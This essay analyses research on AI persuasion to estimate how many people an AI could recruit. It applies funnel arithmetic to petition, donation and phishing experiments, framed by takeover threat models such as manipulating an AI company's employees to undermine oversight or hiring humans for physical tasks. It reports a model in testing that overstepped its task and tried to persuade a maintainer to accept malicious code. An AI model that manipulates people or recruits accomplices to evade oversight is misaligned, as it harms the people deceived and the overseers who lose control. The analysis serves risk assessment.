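# Estimating how many people an AI could recruit from single-conversation persuasion results

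## What is being estimated when conversation results are turned into a number of recruits?

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes what people think or do. The experiments are typically short. Researchers pay volunteers, randomly assign them either to chat with an AI that argues for something or to chat about a neutral subject, and then compare the two groups. The result is an average, such as the increase in agreement with a policy, in points, or the number of extra signatures per hundred people.

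People who study AI misuse, or AI systems that might pursue their own goals, often want to know how many people an AI could get to do things for it if it held a great many conversations, went back to the same people and improved its approach along the way. The experiments do not measure this. People who quote a figure have calculated it, usually with a one-line multiplication that rests on several unstated assumptions.

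### Why anyone wants the number

Software needs help with physical tasks such as carrying a parcel, and an AI system that lacks a password often has to get it from the person who holds it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, doubts that AI persuasion has achieved much outside the laboratory, but describes the worry that an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself might persuade people to act for it. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, ranks superhuman manipulation among the abilities that matter most in the early routes to an AI takeover.

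A person or group may also be behind the conversations. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute cites reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment. It also reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went out of bounds and tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

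The number of people needed varies widely between these cases. The software project had one maintainer to win over. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that undermines oversight by manipulating employees of the company that runs it, and a handful of people might be enough for that. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that is too weak to seize infrastructure safely, so it builds a broad base of human support before acting openly, which would take far more than a dozen people.

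An AI could hire some of its helpers. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can use online labour platforms to hire people for physical tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace for such hiring that opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Those workers have only offered their services, so the figure counts the people available. Persuasion experiments give little guidance on how many of them would accept a given job, since that presumably depends on the pay and on how innocent the job looks.

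### What counts as a recruit

A recruit is a person who carries out a task for a campaign, knowingly or not. A campaign is many contacts run by one actor towards one goal, possibly in parallel and over months. Recruits include an unwitting courier who believes the parcel contains documents, but not a person who does nothing after a chatbot wins them over to a cause.

A number of recruits is of little use without a description of what they would do. The lowest grade of recruitment is getting someone to do one small thing, such as signing a petition or forwarding a message. The next is getting them to act repeatedly, such as by posting every week or running errands for several months. The highest is getting them to do something that is illegal or requires a large personal sacrifice, such as handing over an employer's credentials. Ten people who would do that may matter more than ten thousand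 who would sign a petition.

Nearly all the experimental evidence is at the bottom of this scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which British participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address after a chat of about seven minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. This objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to anything illegal.

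The obstacle to closing this gap is ethical, so better funding would not remove it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure manipulation in finance, health and public policy in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. They considered it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, so they asked participants to commit in principle and to commit money, and treated these commitments as indicators of real harm. Any estimate for the highest grade of act therefore has to extrapolate from milder acts or draw on the history of real recruitment.

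### The basic identity

Fraud offers a working model of how a campaign turns strangers into people who act. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds a relationship by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of such operations and describe three stages: mass first contact, weeks or months of trust-building, and the extraction of money. At each stage some of the targets drop out, or the operators drop them. A sequence of stages from being approached to acting, each with its own pass rate, is a funnel. For recruits it can take this form:

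recruits = people approached × uptake × compliance rate × share who stay and deliver

Uptake is the share of people approached who enter a conversation. The compliance rate is the share of people in a conversation who do what is asked, including those who would have done it anyway. The last factor accounts for people who drop out after the conversation. It is 1 if people act on the spot, as in the petition experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues counted only participants who filled in and submitted the form. If the task comes later or recurs, complying in the conversation is a promise or a first step, and some who comply will forget, lose interest or change their minds.

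Each rate applies only to the people who passed the previous stage. When all the rates come from the same campaign, the identity holds by arithmetic. If they come from different places, such as uptake from an election campaign's text messages and compliance from paid volunteers on a survey platform, the result is an estimate and can be wrong. The few people who answer a stranger's message are unusual. They may be more willing to comply than the volunteers, or they may have replied only because they were bored.

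Now the naive version. Suppose that 1% of the participants in an experiment do what the AI asks, and that an AI can hold a million conversations. Then

1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000 recruits.

The figure is easy to remember, and it depends on five assumptions.

The estimate assumes that everyone talks. In experiments almost everyone does, because they are paid to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' two petition experiments, only 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a conversation. Outside experiments, Tadepalli reports that a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections got replies from 1.7% of the voters its chatbots targeted. If the million refers to people approached, and 2% of them reply, 1% of those comply and half of those follow through, the campaign gets 100 recruits, rather than the 10,000 given by taking 1% of a million. Approaching a million people is also difficult,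 because platforms verify accounts and can close them. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI beat expert human persuaders, also warn against inferring unlimited reach from persuasive skill.

It also treats everyone as equally likely to comply. This doesn't change the expected total if the campaign talks once to each member of a random sample. Whether every person has a 1% chance of complying, or one person in a hundred is certain to comply and the rest never will, the expected total from a million conversations is 10,000. Differences between people matter when the campaign can choose its targets, returns to people who have refused, or moves to a population unlike the one in the experiment.

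If anything, assuming one contact per person makes the estimate too low. A person who refuses the first time may later hear a better pitch, and a campaign that keeps records can learn which pitch to try.

Multiplying the number of contacts by the success rate of a single conversation also assumes that contacts do not affect one another. Someone who feels cheated may warn friends or report the account, so the campaign loses later recruits, while someone enthusiastic may bring friends along.

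Finally, the estimate requires the act measured in the laboratory to be a good proxy for the real one. A 1% rate for signing a petition is almost no evidence about the rate for stealing a file, and it would be a mistake to estimate the second by modestly reducing the first.

Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so the true number could be above or below 10,000. Calling 10,000 a "conservative" figure or a worst case is unjustified.

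### Average effect and compliance rate

A further trap lies in the 1% itself. Experiments mostly report an average effect, the difference in mean outcome between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. The identity calls for a compliance rate. For an act that people either do or do not do, the two are linked in a simple way:

compliance rate = rate in the control group + average effect

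In an invented example, 30% of the control group sign a petition and 45% sign after talking to the AI, an average effect of 15 percentage points. Ten thousand such conversations bring in 4,500 signatures, of which 1,500 are due to the persuasion. A researcher measuring what persuasive skill adds is right to subtract the other 3,000, but a campaign that only needs signatures counts all 4,500.

The average effect can understate how many actions a campaign causes, because it leaves out the effect of being asked. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted about a neutral topic and then received the same invitation to sign as everybody else. Control participants who signed would have done so "anyway" in the sense that they needed no persuasion, but they still had to be asked. Outside the laboratory, asking people is part of the campaign, and many of those 3,000 people might otherwise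 never have come across the petition. If nobody would run an errand unprompted, the campaign causes practically every completed errand, however little the conversation adds to the bare request.

The size of an average effect also depends on what the control group received. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that already favoured one of the options, so the study measured the AI's effect beyond that of the cards. The same conversations would probably have looked more effective if the control group had had a neutral chat instead. Figures from the two designs should not be combined as if they measured the same thing.

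A count of recruits should use only results that measure the share of people who act. An average shift of 10 pp on a 0 to 100 agreement scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and either way it measures agreement rather than action. Average donations have a similar problem. In the donation experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat professional fundraisers by 14.7 pp in the average share of the £1 bonus donated, but by only 6.0 pp in the share of people who gave anything. Only the second figure measures a difference in the number of donors.

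Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. 46% complied with a request from the AI, and 18% with one from the human. These are raw compliance rates, as the identity requires, but the sample is very small. The rates also don't show how many participants would have agreed if a stranger had asked them outright.

### One recruit or many

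The identity gives an expected number. For a plan that needs thousands of people this is the right target, but a plan that needs a single helper calls for the chance of getting at least one. Let p be the probability that one contact, taken through the whole funnel, produces a recruit, and let N be the number of contacts. One contact fails with probability 1 − p. If the contacts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

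chance of at least one recruit = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that 2% of people reply, one in a thousand of those agrees to a risky task, and half of those who agree go through with it. Then p, the chance that a contact becomes a recruit, is 1 in 100,000. After 100,000 contacts, the expected number of recruits is one, but the chance of having at least one is only about 63%. With 300,000 contacts, that chance rises to about 95%.

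At a rate of one recruit per 100,000 contacts, recruiting 10,000 people would take a billion contacts, roughly one for every eight people alive. AI persuasion can therefore be too weak to build a mass movement but still strong enough to find one accomplice.

The formula overstates the chance of getting any recruits because it treats contacts as independent. In practice, the same model makes them all, often with the same script and through the same accounts, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach is worthless or gets blocked at once, and a 50% chance that each contact has a 2 in 100,000 chance of producing a recruit. The expected number of recruits from 100,000 contacts is still one, but the chance of getting any falls from 63% to about 43%.

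N also depends on who can do the job. It can be in the millions if any adult will do, but an insider plot needs someone with access, and a company may have only 1,000 such people. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, approaching each of them once gives about a 1% chance of recruiting at least one. Getting back to 63% would require a rate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, among employees who may have been trained to resist this kind of approach.

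## How much does one conversation with an AI change what people do?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. A smaller group, nearly all from 2026, gave participants a chance to act after the conversation, such as by signing a petition or donating part of their pay. The effects on opinions do not match the effects on actions, which limits what anyone can infer about recruitment from the opinion experiments.

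### Effects on opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of the opinion experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards, agreement was on average 9.4 pp higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 pp.

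Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5.

The researchers also varied the AI's instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since telling a model to make up facts didn't increase its effect.

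Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert humans in four experiments, collecting 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy questions. The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
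|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

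The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

So AI can persuade as well as a very good human persuader, at least in writing. But even very good human persuaders do not change people much. An hour with a world champion debater would not turn most opponents of a policy into activists for it, and nothing in these results suggests that ten minutes with an AI would.

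### Signing a petition

The two British petition experiments mentioned earlier went further and measured whether people signed real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the right of asylum seekers to work. The first had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and the second had 9,950 in March 2026, with 14,779 different people across the two. The researchers instructed the AI to get each participant to sign without revealing that this was its aim.

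The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Ten thousand such conversations would therefore add roughly 1,300 to 2,000 signatures to the number people would give without persuasion.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight ways of getting someone to act, with about 1,000 participants for each:

- stirring empathy and outrage with vivid images
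- helping the person plan when, where and how to act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- leading them through a ladder of growing commitments
- having them imagine regretting not acting
- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
- letting the AI mix any of these as it liked

The differences between the eight were small. Facts, which were so effective at changing opinions, had no special advantage in getting signatures. This suggests that a recruiter's choice of script matters less than aiming the conversation at the act itself, although nobody has shown that this holds for acts people have good reasons to refuse.

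### Why shifts in opinion cannot be converted into recruits

The petition experiments give no sign that signatures rise in proportion to opinion change. So if one AI shifts opinions by 8 points and a newer one shifts them by 12, it doesn't follow that the newer one would also get 50% more signatures.

The researchers measured the AI's effects on opinions and on signatures, then compared them. If conversations that moved opinions more also produced more signatures, the correlation between the two effects would be well above zero, and a perfect straight-line relationship would give 1. The correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and the researchers could not distinguish either from zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. That share was about 0.3% in the first experiment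 and 3% in the second, so the AI's effect on opinions was practically useless for predicting its effect on signatures.

The people whose opinions change most may not be the ones who sign a petition. Someone who already agrees with it at 90 out of 100 can hardly move on the opinion scale, but may well sign after a little encouragement. Someone who moves from 20 to 40 adds a large change to an opinion experiment's results, but still disagrees and so probably won't sign.

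The experiments could have missed a modest link between opinion change and action, because measurement error biases correlations towards zero and a relationship is hard to detect among strategies that all work about equally well. But estimating recruits from opinion shifts requires evidence for a particular conversion rate, and a link too weak to detect in nearly 18,000 responses doesn't provide it.

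The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation support the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of them in Britain, the United States and India using Gemini 3 Pro. The AI argued for a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement, and the researchers then asked participants for commitments.

In the finance experiments, the AI had a large effect on beliefs. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it promoted or had no preference, 49% moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full support, compared with 17% of those who read information cards. Yet the share who asked to discuss their choice with a financial adviser rose only from 17% to 20%, which could be chance. On public policy, the AI had a much smaller effect on beliefs, raising the same measure from 47% to 56%, but the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to 40%, which is too large a difference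 to attribute to chance. This comparison is loose because asking for advice and signing a petition are different acts. In a tighter comparison, between countries, participants in India strengthened their beliefs on policy and health less often than those in Britain and the United States, but made commitments more often.

All these figures come from the version in which the researchers told the AI to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of the AI's messages containing such techniques from 9% to 30%, but it made no significant difference to any of the commitments. An evaluation that only counts manipulative messages would therefore predict recruitment as poorly as one that only measures opinions.

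Petition signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 pp, more than the average opinion shift of 9.4 pp in the *Science* experiments. The units and issues differ, so the gap is weak evidence, but a forecaster who had halved the opinion figure on the assumption that acting is harder than agreeing would have guessed far too low. The same forecaster would probably guess far too high for an act that people find frightening.

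### Giving and risking money

Hackenburg and colleagues' £1 donation experiment was the last of their four with human experts. The AI and 18 professional canvassers asked for money for Save the Children in conversations that lasted about ten minutes. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than a control group that had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. That is about 21 pence and 7 pence more per person. Among people who donated, those who had talked to the AI gave on average 12.9 points more of the bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser. If this difference carried over to repeated work, a campaign might get more work from each person it recruited.

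It isn't clear why the AI did so well. The researchers had told it to explain what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including ones it hadn't been told to use. The researchers note that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

The DeepMind experiments found much weaker effects on donations. Participants had a bonus of about £3 and could give some of it to an organisation that campaigned for their view. Of those who talked to the AI, 15% gave something, compared with 12% of those who read cards, a difference that could just about be chance. The effect might be weaker than for Save the Children because the organisation was invented, so no participant could have heard of it, and because the cards were themselves persuasive. Perhaps most importantly, the AI had argued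 for a policy and not for a donation, whereas in the petition and charity experiments it tried directly to get people to act. Akbulut and colleagues were therefore measuring how much a change of view leads to action, and they found only a small effect.

The result was clearer when participants could stake an extra bonus of about £1 on the investment strategy they had just chosen. Of those who had talked to the AI, 62% staked some of it, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. Participants believed they could double the money and would lose at most half, so staking it was not a sacrifice in the way a donation is. In the health experiments, about one in ten gave up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, whether or not they had talked to an AI.

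### Choosing a product and clicking a link

The largest effect on behaviour comes from an experiment in which the act cost participants nothing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them actively.

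A warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions did reduce it, to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could then identify which books the chatbot had been promoting.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people chose without making them measurably more willing to give up a dollar for it. The change in choice still matters to a seller. If people who picked sponsored books kept them about a third of the time, like everyone else, roughly 20 in 100 people would have given up a dollar for a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, compared with about 7 in 100 after using the search page.

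Redirecting a choice that someone is about to make anyway is evidently much easier than getting them to do something new. This could matter for some threat models. For example, a programmer who asks an AI which software package to install is in much the same position as the reader looking for a book. But most recruitment involves getting people to do something they hadn't planned to do.

Phishing is closer to that, and it is the only test here in which the act would be harmful in real life. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. Counted by email, the rate was 12 out of 268 (4.5%).

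The test used single messages, so it did not measure the effect of a conversation. It had no comparison group, and with only 108 people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The researchers point out that the volunteers may have been more suspicious than usual because they knew about the study and got several emails within days. The wording seems to have mattered, since four of the nine emails got no clicks, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025). Everyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the study, so the test did not measure how many of them would have gone on to enter a password or send money.

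### Ranking the acts by what they cost

The table lists these acts roughly in order of how much a person gives up to do them. The DeepMind results shown are for the AI instructed to manipulate.

| Act | Cost to the person | Comparison group | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one free book over another (Salvi and colleagues) | Nothing | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| Clicking a link in an email (Heiding and Lermen) | A moment | None | 11% |
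| Agreeing to sign an anonymous petition (Akbulut and colleagues) | A moment | 34% | 40% |
| Signing a real petition (the two petition experiments) | Name and email address | Neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 pp more signers |
| Giving from a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Up to £1 | Neutral chat | 21.3 pp more of the bonus |
| Staking a bonus of about £1 (Akbulut and colleagues) | At most half the stake | 52% | 62% |
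| Giving from a bonus of about £3 (Akbulut and colleagues) | Up to £3 | 12% | 15% |
| Handing over savings or a password, or breaking the law | Savings, job or freedom | No experiment | No experiment |

The AI's effect does not shrink steadily from one row to the next. The studies also differ in their comparison groups and in what the AI was trying to achieve, so a curve drawn through these numbers should not be extended to the last row. Within a single study, where the design stays the same, noticeably fewer people act when doing so costs them even a little money. In the DeepMind policy experiments, 40% of those who talked to the AI would sign a petition, but only 15% would give up any of their bonus. Among the book readers, everybody took a free book, but about two thirds gave it up when they could have a dollar instead.

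The acts in the last row carry far greater risks. The most that anyone in these experiments could lose was a few pounds, which the researchers had only just promised them. An employee who hands over credentials may lose their livelihood, and a courier may go to prison. Most people also approve of signing a petition against child poverty or giving to Save the Children, so the AI only had to overcome inertia. To get someone to betray an employer, it would have to overcome fear and usually conscience as well. None of the experiments tested whether an AI can do this.

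Participants in a study also have good reason to feel safe, because they know that researchers are running it and can reasonably assume that nothing terrible will happen if they type their name into a form. They can't assume the same when a stranger contacts them online. On the other hand, the models in these experiments all date from before mid-May 2026, and newer ones may be more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points because OpenAI had trained them differently. That difference was larger than the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

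Evidence about low-stakes acts could bear on serious ones through deception, because people respond to the risk they see and a deceptive campaign can hide the real one. The volunteers who clicked on the coffee offer did not think they were taking a risk, and an unwitting courier thinks the job is an errand. Trust makes this deception easier. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants who did not know that one of their two partners was an AI reported more trust in it than in the human. The results for clicks and signatures are therefore a better guide to recruiting people who don't know what they are taking part in than people who do. Even then, the task has to look harmless throughout, and a request for a password or someone's savings rarely does.

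## How many of the people an AI approaches will talk to it?

Everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part before the AI messaged them. Outside a study, most people who get a message from a stranger don't answer. In the trials and election campaigns with published figures, about 0.4% to 10% of the people an AI contacted in writing replied.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

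In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, meaning it reaches them and they pay attention to it. They can then accept it or not. In the funnel, uptake corresponds to receiving the message, and the compliance rate corresponds to accepting it.

Paid experiments don't measure how many people would engage with an AI that approached them, because the researchers pay participants for their attention and often exclude those who don't give it. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, they excluded participants who left before the conversation began or who failed an automated check of whether they were engaging with it. These exclusions make sense for measuring how persuasive a conversation is, but an estimate of how many people a campaign could recruit has to include those who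 ignore it.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their two paid experiments, a chatbot changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. They also tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot.

In February 2025, a $199.74 Meta advertising campaign invited people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot, which is 0.4% of the accounts reached.

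In March they offered $1 for a conversation. This time 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 248 went through to the chat. Of those 248, 59% wrote nothing and the other 102 wrote at least one message. Seventy-three wrote at least two, so 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement had a minimal exchange. Since 168 people claimed the dollar, at least 66 of them wrote nothing.

The researchers calculated the cost of a conversation by dividing what they had spent by the number of people who wrote at least once, then adding about five cents for running the model. A conversation cost $3.68 with the unpaid advertisement and $2.64 with the paid one. On Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, a conversation cost $2.39.

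They then needed to know how many conversations it takes to persuade one person. In their first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college was still about 5 percentage points higher than in the control group a month after the conversation. At that rate, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter. Multiplying the three costs by 20 gives $74, $53 and $48, hence the published range of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. The experiment measured support for a policy, so the people persuaded would not necessarily vote differently.

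The researchers also estimated how far this could scale. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 extra supporters. For Meta, they imagined showing the paid advertisement to 130 million people, roughly half of American adults:

130,000,000 × 73/8,253 ≈ 1.1 million conversations

1.1 million × 5% ≈ 57,000 persuaded voters

The projection includes only people who wrote at least two messages, whereas the $53 figure includes everyone who wrote at least one. With the stricter count, the cost rises to about $73 per persuaded voter, and the whole campaign would cost about $4.2 million.

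Both results are probably optimistic. A university ran these advertisements, and the researchers point out that people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors. The typical participant in their experiments wrote four messages, so someone who writes two is exposed to less persuasion. When the researchers compared transcripts, they also found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta.

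Based on the same figures, reaching a million accounts with the unpaid advertisement would cost about $14,000 and start about 3,800 conversations. If 1% of the people in those conversations then did one small thing for the campaign, it would have about 38 recruits, at about $370 each, compared with the naive estimate of 10,000.

### Are chatbots cheaper than advertisements?

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with conventional advertising costs $100, which made the chatbot look cheaper, but that conclusion depends on an uneven assumption.

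Campaign practitioners told the researchers that YouTube advertisements cost about five cents per view in the 2024 election season. In the first experiment, a video and the chatbot each had an effect of about 5 points after a month. But participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

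The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, but didn't cut the chatbot's effect at all. They had some reason to choose such a low figure, because field experiments on campaigning often find almost no effect and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Cutting a 5-point effect to 1% of its size leaves 0.05 points, so it takes 2,000 views to persuade one person, which costs $100 at five cents per view.

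The last column of this table shows what happens if both effects shrink to 14% of their size in the experiment, or 0.7 points.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost with both effects cut to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, people from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
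| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |

If the effects of the video advertisement and the chatbot shrink by the same proportion outside the experiment, the advertisement keeps the same cost advantage, because a conversation from the unpaid Meta advertisement costs about 74 times as much as a view. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, the ranking reverses if just over 2% of the video's effect survives outside the experiment, making the video advertisement cheaper than all three ways of using the chatbot.

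The $526 is still not a good estimate of what a chatbot would cost. The researchers asked the experts only about advertisements, and a chatbot's effect may well shrink less, because a person who types replies must be paying some attention, while a viewer can look away. Newer models are also more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that they had 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of campaign advertisements in paid experiments. That advantage is small next to a 74-fold difference in cost.

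For recruitment, an AI can combine advertisements and chatbots. An advertisement can't answer questions or give someone instructions, but it can bring people to a chatbot that does, which is how Chen and colleagues used it.

### Replies to texts and phone calls

Political campaigns in the United States have begun using AI to text voters, and some get higher reply rates than the Meta advertisements did. The 1.7% reply rate mentioned earlier, which Tadepalli takes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, came from one campaign in the 2026 midterms. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, so the campaign had long conversations with two or three of every thousand voters it targeted.

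A partner at Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave higher figures in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per hundred texts. Both sets of figures could be right if each person gets several texts, or if the firm doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation. The firm sells the service, so it has an interest in reporting high numbers.

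Phone calls seem to do no better. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes calls for the candidate Matt Diemer in which a voice introduced itself as an AI volunteer. Civox, which made the calls, said that fewer than one in ten people pick up a robocall, whether the voice is human or AI, and that most of those who answered Diemer's hung up within seconds.

| How the AI reached people | What counts as uptake | Share |
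|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta advertisement (Chen and colleagues) | Writing one message | 0.4% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 (Chen and colleagues) | Writing one message | 1.2% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 (Chen and colleagues) | Writing two messages | 0.9% |
| Texts from one midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | Replying | 1.7% |
| Texts from Vector Political (WNYC) | Replying | 5–10% |
| Texts from Vector Political (WNYC) | Exchanging ten or more texts | 0.5–2% |
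| Phone calls (The Star) | Picking up | Under 10% |
| Paid petition experiments (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Staying in the study after assignment to a conversation | 96–97% |

When uptake is multiplied by a compliance rate, both should use the same definition of a conversation. The petition experiments measured compliance after chats of about seven minutes. Most of the 5% to 10% of people who send any reply stop after a few texts, so applying the petition rate to all of them would overstate the number of recruits. The share who exchange ten or more texts is a better match.

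### Does it matter whether people know it is an AI?

People dislike the idea of a political campaign contacting them through a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of a campaign contacting them on an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign used a human or a chatbot, and in whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

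Participants considered the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An open attempt to persuade had the same five effects. The researchers did not report that using AI similarly reduced willingness to take part, the outcome closest to uptake. Nobody in the experiment received an actual message, so it is hard to say how many replies a campaign would lose by using a chatbot openly.

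Some campaigns already present their chatbots as a source of information. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that undecided voters in the 2026 race for a seat on the state's Supreme Court got texts from a self-described virtual assistant that offered to answer questions about one of the candidates. The assistant was meant to help that candidate win.

Once a conversation has started, an AI seems to be just as persuasive if it admits to being an AI. In one of their paid experiments, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself either as an AI or as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, and it was equally persuasive in both roles. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed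 their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. People might resist more if the AI asked for something that could leave them worse off.

### The gap between the laboratory and the world

People disagreed in 2026 about whether AI persuasion works outside experiments, and much of the dispute was about how many people would talk to the AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that volunteers in experiments probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI as a source by default.

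*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues more generally that differences in reach usually determine which digital content has the most influence. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content does, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

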